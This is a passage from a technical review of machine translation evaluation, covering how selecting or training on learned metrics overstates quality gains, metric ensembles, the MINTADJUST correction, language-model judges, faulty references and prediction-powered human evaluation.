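| original Qwen3-8B | 59.25 | 63.04 | 44.82 |
| trained Qwen3-8B | 68.14 | 73.51 | 48.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.13 | 77.84 | 56.21 |
| share of the gap closed | 100% | 71% | 28% |

In Turkish, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scores level with DeepSeek on CometKiwi, which was part of the reward. It is still clearly behind on xCOMET, which was not in the reward but belongs to the same family as CometKiwi. On chrF++, most of the original gap remains, although that metric was also part of the reward. For English to Finnish, training closed 72% of the gap on CometKiwi, 66% on xCOMET and 28% on chrF++. Scores improved on all three metrics in both languages, so the training probably did help. But the claim that it brought the model level with DeepSeek in Turkish depends entirely on CometKiwi.

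When existing metrics fail on a type of text, developers can train a new judge before training the translator. Qiu and colleagues did this for Chinese social media posts, where xCOMET and CometKiwi gave higher average scores to translations with severe errors. They trained Qwen3-8B as the judge on 13,128 translations that people had rated from 0 to 3. Early in training, they gave the model notes explaining the slang in each post, then gradually withdrew them so that it had to interpret the posts without help.

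The new judge ranked translations in the right order on average, giving error-free ones 1.70 and those with severe errors 0.73. Its agreement with the human ratings was 0.370 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the conventional metrics reached at most 0.071. When Qiu and colleagues used the judge as a reward, the share of low-quality translations fell from 25.6% to 4.9% in what they describe as an independent evaluation. However, a judge with a kappa of 0.370 still makes many errors, which longer training could amplify.

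Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from human raters. They first had Gemini 3 Flash rate translations by LLaMAX3-8B before and after training with the full reward. The average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Part of that improvement came from using the right language, since the evaluation gave wrong-language outputs the lowest score.

The effect of producing the correct language is clearest for translation into Swahili. Before training, 83% of the outputs were in Swahili. Afterwards nearly all were, and the average xCOMET score rose from 53.68 to 62.20. If the wrong-language outputs scored zero, the original model's correct-language outputs averaged about 64, slightly more than the trained model's. Better language control could therefore account for the whole gain in Swahili. The same rough calculation over all languages leaves about two thirds of the xCOMET gain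 unexplained. GlotLID identified the language in both the reward and the evaluation, so these figures would miss any text whose language it misidentifies.

Native speakers then compared translations from the original and trained models, shown in random order:

| Language pair | Trained model better | Equal | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

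The raters preferred the trained model in both language pairs, so reinforcement learning on a metric can produce improvements that people notice. But they judged only these two pairs, and the original model was weak in many languages, which left plenty of room for improvement. The raters also did not see translations from the model trained on selected outputs, whose spBLEU was only 0.67 points lower, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed reinforcement learning's much larger advantage on xCOMET and MetricX.

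## Does selecting with several metrics make the gain real?

Selecting with several different metrics can produce an improvement that human raters notice, but the metrics still overestimate its size. Raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues found significantly less error in translations selected with a mix of metrics than in those from greedy decoding, whereas selecting with a single metric generally brought no improvement. The mix has to be varied, because two metrics from the same family did no better together than greedy decoding.

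### Which errors does averaging remove?

If one metric overrates a candidate but the others make different mistakes, most of them will score it lower, which brings down its average. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the metrics share, because that error raises every score.

The normal model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. As before, there are 128 candidates, the greedy translation is 2 units better than the average candidate, and each metric's errors have a total variance of 1. The table shows how true quality changes when a system switches from greedy decoding to choosing the candidate with the best average score across the metrics.

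| Metrics averaged | Half the error variance shared | No shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.04 | +0.12 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.37 |
| 10 | +0.08 | +0.47 |
| no limit | +0.12 | +0.59 |

Two metrics with unrelated errors do as well here as any number of metrics that share half their error variance.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, express the same idea as an identity. Let û be the human score of a candidate, u₁ to u_k its automatic scores, and ū their average. Then

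$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(\hat{u} - u_j)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(\bar{u} - u_j)^2$$

They call the first term on the right bias and the second diversity, and they average both over all the candidates. Suppose people give a translation 70 and two metrics give it 80 and 66. The metrics' average is 73, and its squared error is 9, which is the bias (58) minus the diversity (49). If the metrics give 80 and 82 instead, the squared error is 122 − 1 = 121. These two scores are close together, so averaging them barely reduces the error.

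In their analysis of MBR decoding, the separate scores come from comparing a candidate with different pseudo-references, but they expect combining different metrics to help for the same reason. They also show that the bias and diversity terms share a component, so it is hard to increase diversity without increasing bias. A bad metric, for example, adds diversity by disagreeing with the others, but it also adds error. However, the identity concerns how accurate the scores are, and selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly.

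### Averaging ranks

Metrics use different scales, so Kovacs and colleagues average ranks instead of scores:

1. Each metric scores all 128 candidates, the reference-based ones as in MBR decoding.
2. The program ranks the candidates under each metric, from 0 for the best to 127 for the worst.
3. It averages each candidate's ranks across the metrics.
4. It returns the candidate with the lowest average.

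With four candidates and three metrics, the ranks might look like this:

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |

B wins, although every metric on its own would have chosen something else.

Ranks also offer some protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a wildly overrated candidate gets the same rank of 0 as one that narrowly comes first. But they limit how much a metric can lower a candidate's standing when it correctly detects an error. Suppose eight of nine metrics give a candidate rank 5, while the ninth gives it rank 127 because it contains a wrong number. Its average rank is 18.6, which still beats a correct candidate with rank 20 under all nine.

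Kovacs and colleagues also tried selecting translations by the median, the upper quartile or the worst of each candidate's ranks. Most of these rules gave similar metric scores. Raters judged only translations selected by average rank.

The ensemble at the centre of their results, rankAvg:noNC, consists of metrics whose licences permit commercial use. This criterion has nothing to do with the metrics' errors, but it produces a varied group:

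- the learned metrics MetricX-23, MetricX-QE, COMET-22 and BLEURT;
- YiSi;
- the lexical metrics BLEU, chrF, chrF++ and TER;
- AfriCOMET and AfriCOMET-QE for African languages, and IndicCOMET for Indian ones.

The study's list also includes CometKiwi-22. This may be a mistake, because the related ensembles leave it out and the translations that rankAvg:noNC selects score no higher on CometKiwi-22 than those selected by a similar ensemble without it (78.5 against 78.6).

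### Filtering first to save computation

Applying several reference-based metrics to every pair of candidates takes a lot of computation, so Kovacs and colleagues also tried two-step ensembles, which shrink the pool with one or more QE metrics before MBR decoding. The table counts runs of neural metrics per sentence for a pool of 128 candidates, leaving out the extra metrics for African and Indian languages. The four reference-based metrics are MetricX-23, COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi.

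| Method | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| reranking with one QE metric | 128 | 128 |
| MBR with one metric | 128² | 16,384 |
| filter to 32, then MBR with one metric | 128 + 32² | 1,152 |
| filter to 32, then MBR with four metrics | 128 + 4 × 32² | 4,224 |
| rank average of one QE and four reference-based metrics | 128 + 4 × 128² | 65,664 |

The filtered four-metric ensemble needs about a quarter as many runs as ordinary MBR decoding with one metric, and about a fifteenth as many as the full rank average. The lexical metrics in rankAvg:noNC add another 65,536 comparisons, but these take little compute. Runs are only a rough measure of time, because a program can reuse COMET-22's encodings of single texts, whereas MetricX-23 has to process every pair in full.

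Compute still limits which metrics researchers use for selection. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), a study of how to stop generating candidates early, uses COMET-22 or CometKiwi-22 to select from up to 512 candidate translations per sentence. It leaves out newer metrics such as MetricX because they would be "prohibitively expensive" at that scale.

A tighter filter saves more computation but makes the result depend more on the QE metric. With MetricX-QE as the main filter and four or more metrics in the second step, BLEURT falls from 79.8 when 64 candidates are kept to 79.4 with 32 and 77.4 with four, while the MetricX-QE score improves throughout. The BLEURT score with four candidates is practically the same as for greedy decoding. At that point the method is close to plain reranking with MetricX-QE, which did badly with human raters.

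### What the raters found

Raters judged four of these combinations in all six language pairs. The table gives their MQM error scores, where lower is better and an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding. The source language is Chinese in the Chinese pair and English in the other five. The "MetricX pair" filters with MetricX-QE and then applies MBR decoding with MetricX-23. The "filtered mix" uses the same kind of filter but adds COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi and, where they apply, the regional metrics to the MBR step.

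| Selected with | German | Chinese | Swahili | Hausa | Hindi | Malayalam | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| MetricX-23 | 2.38 | 3.15* | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* | 1.77* |
| MetricX pair | 2.13 | 2.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| rankAvg:noNC | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75* | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31* | 1.27* |
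| same, no lexical metrics | 1.83 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.28* | 1.28* |
| filtered mix | 1.69* | 2.55 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.70* | 1.39* | 1.27* |

Kovacs and colleagues name rankAvg:noNC as the best system overall, and its improvement over greedy decoding was significant (p < 0.001). It reduced the error score by 0.25 points per segment, equivalent to one fewer minor error in every four segments. It also beat each individual metric they tested in five of the six language pairs. The exception was English to Hindi, where MetricX-23 alone scored 0.70.

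The best mixed ensemble has a negligible lead over the others. Removing the lexical metrics changed the overall score by only 0.01, so they were not the reason for the improvement. The filtered mix matched the best ensemble with a small fraction of the computation. Adding more metrics did not clearly help. An ensemble of all the metrics scored 2.07 for German and 2.43 for Chinese, the only languages for which it was rated.

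The most direct evidence that using varied metrics helps comes from comparing the MetricX pair with the filtered mix. For German, Chinese, Hindi and Malayalam, both use the same filter, so their second step starts with the same 32 candidates. Adding metrics from outside the MetricX family to that step lowered the error score in all four languages.

The mixed ensembles also avoided the loss of accuracy that comes with selecting by a single metric. Selecting with MetricX-23 raised accuracy errors from 0.80 to 0.98 points per segment, while the ensemble rankAvg:noNC lowered them to 0.70. Both reduced errors of style, terminology and local convention, from 0.43 to 0.30 with MetricX-23 and to 0.28 with the ensemble. Neither changed fluency much.

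In the example of the seller who has not yet shipped an item, rankAvg:noNC selected "not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which does not falsely claim that the item was out of stock. This translation lost 2 points for fluency and none for accuracy. The greedy translation was almost identical and lost 1 point.

The same example shows how noisy the ratings are. The rater marked a major accuracy error in the translation selected with the MetricX pair, which said that the item "is not yet ready", but no errors in the one selected with CometKiwi-23-XXL, which said that it "was not ready yet". Such inconsistencies should largely cancel out over all the rated segments, but they make results for a single language pair less certain. The improvement from rankAvg:noNC is significant only for Swahili and Malayalam when each language pair is considered separately.

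All of these human ratings are of translations from one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. A newer model may leave less room for improvement, or its candidates may contain errors that every metric in the ensemble misses.

### Do the metrics still exaggerate?

The ensembles improved scores on metrics not used for selection. In the next table, the metric scores are averages over 14 language pairs, and the human scores cover the six pairs that people rated. MetricX-23 and human MQM are error scores, so lower is better.

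| Selected with | MetricX-23 | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | chrF | Human MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| MetricX pair | 0.662 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| rankAvg:noNC | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 57.4 | 1.27 |
| same, no lexical metrics | 0.968 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 56.1 | 1.28 |
| filtered mix | 0.911 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 55.1 | 1.27 |

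The last two ensembles contain no xCOMET or CometKiwi metrics, yet selecting with them gives higher xCOMET and CometKiwi scores than selecting with any single metric from outside those two groups. Kovacs and colleagues take this as evidence that combining metrics reduces the bias towards each one. Similarly, selecting with an ensemble of all the non-lexical metrics gave a chrF score of 55.6, which was higher than the 55.3 for COMET-22, the best single learned metric on chrF, but still lower than greedy decoding.

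These automatic scores predict the human results poorly. xCOMET-XXL scores the MetricX pair slightly higher than rankAvg:noNC, although raters found no improvement with the MetricX pair and a significant one with rankAvg:noNC. chrF ranks those two correctly but places the last two ensembles below greedy decoding, contrary to the raters.

The ensemble's gain is real, but MetricX-23 overstates it, so some over-optimisation remains. For Swahili, rankAvg:noNC lowers the MetricX-23 error score by 0.64 points but the human error score by only 0.28. For Hausa, the reductions are 0.88 and 0.17. Both scores estimate MQM error, though the raters saw only a sample of the texts. The overstatement is smaller than when selecting with MetricX-23 alone, which lowered that metric's error score for Swahili by 1.10 points while the human score got slightly worse.

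A larger ensemble also leaves fewer metrics for checking the result. The ensemble rankAvg:noNC uses at least nine of the 14 metrics in the main comparison. The rest are versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi, which come from the same developers as COMET-22, a metric in the ensemble.

### Several versions of one metric

To gain diversity without finding more metrics, Kamigaito and colleagues propose training one metric several times from different random starting points and averaging the scores. This could cancel errors that depend on the starting point. But all the copies would still learn from the same ratings, so any weakness in those ratings, such as too few examples of mistranslated numbers, would probably affect every copy.

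Lyu and colleagues vary the source text instead. They create several versions of it, by paraphrasing it or by translating a draft translation back into the source language, and average one QE metric's scores over them. They report better results than with QE reranking or standard MBR decoding. Averaging can remove errors caused by the wording of one source sentence, but not the metric's general tendency to overrate certain translations.

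Metrics that really differ may still be too weak for averaging to help much. *In the Blind* (2026) selects translations with a weighted combination of MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, and tests each metric against human scores for translations from 37 WMT25 systems. Each agreed with the human scores on only 56–58% of segment-level pairs. If three metrics were each right 57% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 60% of the time. Shared errors would reduce that gain.

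The weights reflect each metric's correlation with human scores on the best translation of each paragraph, which was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. However, these figures come from comparing translations of different paragraphs, not of the same one. Giving MetricX most of the weight also makes the combination closer to selecting with a single metric.

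## How should a system optimised on a metric be evaluated?

Developers who have used a metric to select translations or train a system need people to rate at least a sample of the output. Any automatic check may share errors with the optimised metric, so none can establish the size of the gain by itself. Automatic checks are still useful because they expose some faults with little effort and can reduce the number of human ratings needed.

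| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| metric from another family | errors peculiar to the optimised metric | errors that both metrics make |
| lexical metric | added text, output in the wrong language | improvements that use different words from the reference |
| set of metrics | segments on which the metrics disagree | errors common to the whole set |
| language model as judge | changes of meaning, ignored instructions | faults that a similar judge rewarded in training |
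| corrected score | gains that other metrics do not support | errors shared with those other metrics |
| human sample | the size and direction of the gain | small gains and rare failures |

When a system optimised on one learned metric is checked with a learned metric from another family, a fall in the second metric is more informative than a rise. Errors that the two metrics share usually push the second score up, so if it falls anyway, the translations have probably got worse. A rise is weaker evidence that they have improved. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, BLEURT rose for all eight systems, including those whose human ratings fell.

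Lexical metrics tend to underrate systems optimised on a learned metric. BLEU fell by almost 9 points when Freitag and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, although translators found fewer errors. But in Liu and colleagues' model trained without the alignment check, a fall in spBLEU reflected a real failure that xCOMET did not detect. After a large fall in a lexical metric, developers therefore have to read the translations to find out whether they have improved or got worse.

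### Why score-to-agreement tables fail

A developer who reports a gain of one COMET point usually wants to know whether people would notice it. The tables in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* convert such a gain into the likelihood that human raters prefer the higher-scoring system. Pombal and colleagues cite a likelihood of over 90% for a gain of more than one point on COMET-22, and 95% for a gain of almost two points.

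The conversion works only if a metric's errors largely cancel out over a test set, as they do for ordinary systems. In the earlier normal example, the metric's error has a standard deviation of 1 on a single translation and only about 0.03 when averaged over 1,000 segments. But a system that picks the best of 128 candidates favours positive errors in every segment, so its average error is +1.83 however many segments there are.

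Pombal and colleagues also found this distortion when they compared COMET scores with human ratings. In the WMT24 results for English to Chinese, raters ranked GPT-4 best, and Tower had used COMET to select its output. They compared both with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. For a given difference in human score, the COMET difference was more favourable to Tower than to GPT-4.

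A special table for optimised systems would not be much use either, because the right conversion depends on the selecting metric, the pool size and the baseline. In the normal example, selecting from 20 candidates raises the score by 0.64 over greedy decoding but lowers true quality by 0.68. Selecting from 1,000 raises the score by 2.58 and true quality by 0.29.

### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

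Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the optimised metric would have said if nobody had optimised it. It needs no human ratings. In their main test, the optimised metric was COMET-22 and the procedure was as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET. They used Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-XL.
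3. Train a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its four other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It had 1,000 trees, each at most four splits deep.
4. Score the output of every system in the comparison with the four other metrics, and replace each COMET score with the model's prediction.
5. Average the predictions for each system.

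Suppose Tower selects a translation that scores 90 on COMET, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics average 87 on COMET. MINTADJUST would give the selected translation a score of about 87.

The correction removes only the part of the gain that does not also appear in the other metrics. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that selection inflates those metrics as well, and hope that using many of them dilutes the bias. In the normal example, switching from greedy decoding to the best of 128 candidates lowers true quality by 0.17 but raises the checking metric by 0.75. A linear version of MINTADJUST with that checking metric as its only input would give an estimated gain of 0.56. This is much closer to the true change than the optimised metric's gain of 1.67, but it still has the wrong sign.

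### Does the correction rank systems better?

To test MINTADJUST, Pombal and colleagues measured its agreement with human raters by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For N systems,

$$\mathrm{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Here p^h is the p-value from a test of whether human raters prefer system i to system j, and p^m is the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence for system i, a value near 1 is strong evidence for system j, and 0.5 favours neither. SPA therefore penalises a metric when the strength of its evidence differs from that of the human ratings, as well as when it favours the wrong system. If the human p-value is 0.40, a metric with a p-value of 0.35 scores 0.95 for that pair, but a metric with a p-value of 0.01 scores only 0.61.

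They applied SPA to the WMT24 results in all 11 language pairs, using only system pairs that included Tower. The "strong" columns keep only Tower's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The segment columns give the share of translation pairs that each evaluator ordered as the raters did. If the raters scored two translations equally, an evaluator gets credit only for an exact tie, which lowers all these shares.

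| Evaluator | SPA, all | SPA, strong | Segments, all | Segments, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 | 0.4548 | 0.4328 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 | 0.4716 | 0.4345 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | 0.4968 | 0.4510 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.8219 | 0.6522 | 0.4868 | 0.4385 |
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 | 0.4955 | 0.4458 |
| AutoRank, four metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | | |
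| AutoRank by segment | 0.8190 | 0.6757 | 0.4978 | 0.4509 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 | 0.4956 | 0.4551 |

MINTADJUST has the highest SPA in both columns, but over all pairs it beats uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Among strong systems the margin is 0.0071. Nearly every language pair has three strong competitors, so one comparison whose p-value moved about 0.23 closer to the raters' could account for that margin. But MINTADJUST was more consistent across languages. When Pombal and colleagues ranked the evaluators within each language pair, its average rank among strong systems was 1.5, compared with 2.2 for COMET.

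The other single metrics did no better than COMET, even though Tower had used COMET to select its translations. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX, as is usually advised, would not have improved the evaluation.

Several evaluators have identical SPA, 0.8199 over all pairs or 0.6476 among strong systems. The most likely reason is that they all ranked Tower above every competitor with near certainty. If so, an evaluator that ignored the translations and always ranked Tower first would also score 0.8199, only 0.0079 less than MINTADJUST.

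The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. The next table gives the SPA over all pairs for different inputs, all of which exclude COMET. "AutoRank by segment" puts each metric's segment scores on a common scale and averages them, without regression.

| Input metrics | AutoRank by segment | MINTADJUST, trained on Tower greedy | MINTADJUST, trained on all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
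| the four in the main test | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8347 |
| all available | 0.8334 | 0.8356 | 0.8356 |
| QE only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8656 |
| neural only | 0.8199 | 0.8225 | 0.8236 |
| lexical only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6505 |

Switching from the four original inputs to reference-based metrics raises MINTADJUST's score by 0.0234. With those same inputs, the regression scores only 0.0055 higher than plain averaging. Lexical metrics do badly alone, but the sets that combine them with neural metrics do better than neural metrics alone, perhaps because the lexical metrics differ from COMET in useful ways.

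The last column matters in practice because outside evaluators rarely have a system's greedy output, as was the case for WMT's organisers with Tower. Training on the other systems' translations worked at least as well as training on greedy output.

The best result, 0.8656, comes from trying many combinations on the same human ratings, so it is probably somewhat too high. The test also covers only one optimised system and one optimised metric, both from Unbabel, where Pombal and colleagues work. MINTADJUST may help more or less with another metric or with a system trained by reinforcement learning.

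### Language models as judges

The strongest language models have only recently become the most accurate automatic evaluators of translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reported that large language models did well at comparing systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them at evaluating single segments. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the best language-model judges led at both tasks.

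Weaker judges did not have this lead. One that used the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 on segments and 0.884 on systems, below chrF on both. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) also notes that judges' agreement with people varies widely by annotation scheme, language pair and domain. It cites findings that judges may penalise creative solutions in literary translation and that a language model tends to favour its own output.

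Results for Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, show why consistency is a poor guide to a judge's reliability. Ten professional annotators and ten runs of TransRubric scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. On a typical translation, the annotators' scores had a standard deviation of 15.57 points, compared with 3.31 for TransRubric's. But repeated runs use the same models, so they share the same biases. When choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric matched the experts' reference scores 59.91% of the time, only about five points above the annotators' average of 54.7%.

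A judge is also no longer independent once developers use it to build the system. Tencent intended TransRubric to guide development and measure progress. It averages the scores given by two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. Tencent also graded the same translations with GEMBA, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The table shows some results for translation among 31 languages, excluding Chinese and English.

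| System | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2-30B | 88.28 | 88.54 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | 92.12 | 89.14 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.82 | 89.86 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (thinking) | 91.85 | 90.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (thinking) | 92.83 | 90.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (thinking) | 95.08 | 90.04 |

Hy-MT3 improves on its predecessor by 3.84 points on TransRubric but by only 0.60 on GEMBA. GEMBA's scores are closer together near the top, which explains part of the difference, but the rankings also change. Hy-MT3 scores slightly above Gemini and Qwen3.8-Max on TransRubric and below both on GEMBA. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of TransRubric's two judges, has the highest TransRubric score of any system tested but only the fifth-highest GEMBA score. Self-preference, development against a judge, or a difference in how the two metrics weight errors would each produce this pattern, and only human ratings could show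 which explanation is right.

Kocmi and colleagues used LLM judges even more widely to build and evaluate Cohere's North Small Translate. The judges filtered training data, supplied the training reward, picked the best of several translations and graded the finished system. The model behind the judge varied, but the prompt stayed the same. The team chose LLM judges after a test on 24,000 human-rated segments in ten languages, in which a GPT-5.4 judge ordered 51.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET-XL.

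North Small Translate scored 7.1 points higher than Command A+, the general-purpose Cohere model built on the same foundation, under the final judge on the WMT26 texts. On the older WMT24++ texts, Command A+ scored 0.4 points higher under xCOMET-XL. Kocmi and colleagues argue that the older texts have become too easy, leaving so few errors that differences in xCOMET scores reflect preferences about wording more than real mistakes. Human raters found major errors in 15.8% of one strong system's WMT24 segments and 24.0% of its WMT26 segments, across nine languages. Training on judges' preferences could also have produced the conflict between the two results.

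Reinforcement learning itself did not inflate the system's evaluation score, which went from 80.1 to 80.0 on WMT25 texts. It made translation worse in a few low-resource languages, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the training judge's weakness in those languages. A judge used in the evaluation detected the damage, but could have missed it if it had been equally weak in those languages.

### When the reference is wrong

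Reference-based checks also depend on the quality of the reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024, in which raters marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' output. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The share of reference segments with at least one error ranged from 18.6% to 41.9% across the 2024 pairs, and from 18.6% to 86.7% over all three years.

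If a system translates a passage better than the reference does, a metric that rewards similarity to the reference may score the improvement as a loss. A developer could then mistake a real gain from selection for over-optimisation.

Kim and colleagues also tested how specific reference errors affect metric scores. For translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, they kept each translation fixed, damaged its reference in one of seven ways, and checked whether the score rose. The score should fall or stay the same, because the damaged reference is worse. The table shows how often it rose instead.

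| Metric | Average of seven types | Reference in the wrong language | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15% | 0% | 98% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 0% | 95% |
| UniTE | 12% | 4% | 65% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 8% | 12% | 27% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 7% | 14% | 23% |

xCOMET and MetricX were the most robust overall, but they sometimes preferred a reference in an unrelated language to the correct one. Changed names caused the most trouble for every metric. They reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs when the metrics ranked nine systems.

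The result for names needs caution. With the altered references, chrF rose by 43 points on average for the same translations. It should have fallen for translations with the right name, because the reference no longer contained that name. GPT-5.5 produced the altered references and may have changed more than the names, bringing the wording closer to that of machine translations. The test would then partly measure this change of wording.

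References are also becoming less independent of the systems they help to evaluate. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) told participants that any references would be machine translations, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. If that process uses a learned metric, the references will tend to be translations that score well on it, and a system optimised on the same metric may benefit even when it is evaluated with a different one. QE metrics don't use references, so faulty references don't affect them, but developers often optimise systems on these metrics.

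### Correcting a metric with human ratings

A small human-rated sample can reveal how far a metric overstates a gain, and developers can then subtract the excess. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. Two systems translate the same segments, a metric scores all the translations, and people rate both systems' translations of a random subset. The estimated human gain is

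$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\overline{\Delta Y}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

ΔF is the difference between the two systems' metric scores on a segment, ΔY is the difference between their human scores, and a bar marks an average. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the metric. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human ratings.

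For example, suppose that people rate 400 segments and leave 10,000 unrated, and that the metric predicts scores on the raters' scale. On the unrated segments, the metric shows an average gain of +2.0. On the rated ones, it shows +2.1 but the raters find only +0.6, so the metric overstates the gain by 1.5. With λ = 1, the corrected gain is

$$2.0 + (0.6 - 2.1) = +0.5$$

With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.0 + (0.6 − 1.05) = +0.55. For any fixed λ, the metric's bias cancels out, even for the optimised metric, because the metric's expected gain is added once and subtracted once.

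However, the rated segments must be a random sample of the whole set. The method would not work properly with WMT25's human ratings, for example, because the organisers chose the segments on which the systems differed most. The metric might overstate the gain by a different amount on those segments than on the rest.

The metric's role is to make the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between ΔY and ΔF, and unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction of about ρ². The same precision then takes about ρ² fewer human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi average this fraction over pairs of systems to compare metrics. With a correlation of 0.28, a metric saves about 8% of the ratings. With 0.74, close to the best judges' segment correlation at WMT26, it saves about 55%. (The WMT26 figure groups the pairs differently, so the second saving is only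 a rough guide.)

Selecting on a metric probably weakens its correlation with raters, so it is likely to reduce the number of human ratings needed by less than an unrelated metric would. Suppose again that human score differences in the example have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 400 ratings alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.49 around the estimated gain. Adding a metric with a correlation of 0.74 would narrow the interval to about ±0.34, enough to distinguish a gain of 0.5 from zero.

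Researchers have to estimate the best λ from the rated sample, so the guarantee is only approximate in small samples. Gao, Sicilia and Shi also offer a permutation test that does not assume a normal distribution, but it requires the score differences to be symmetric around their average.

Correcting the average will not reliably expose rare failures. If one segment in 500 has a disastrous translation, a random sample of 400 has only a 55% chance of including one. Automatic checks on the full test set are better suited to finding these cases. The method also cannot correct mistakes that the raters share.

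### A reporting procedure

These results suggest four steps for reporting a gain from an optimised system:

1. Declare every metric used in development. The list should cover data filtering, preference labels, rewards, reranking and the choice between versions of the model, since keeping the best-scoring version is also a form of selection. For a language-model judge, it should give both the model and the prompt.
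2. Compare the output with greedy output from the same model. If the metric also trained the model, add greedy output from the model before that training. Comparisons with other developers' systems mix the effect of optimisation with differences in size and training data.
3. Report unrelated metrics by segment as well as on average. Give the share of segments on which each metric rises and falls, and read those where the optimised metric rises most while another falls. Check every segment for the wrong language, changed numbers and names, and missing or added text.
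4. Have people rate the decisive comparison. To claim that selection helps, that means selected output against greedy output; to claim that the system beats a rival, it means the system against that rival. Draw the segments at random, have the same rater score both versions without knowing which is which, and give a confidence interval. Prediction-powered evaluation can make the interval narrower. Without human ratings, report the result as a gain on the metric and leave open how much the translations improved.
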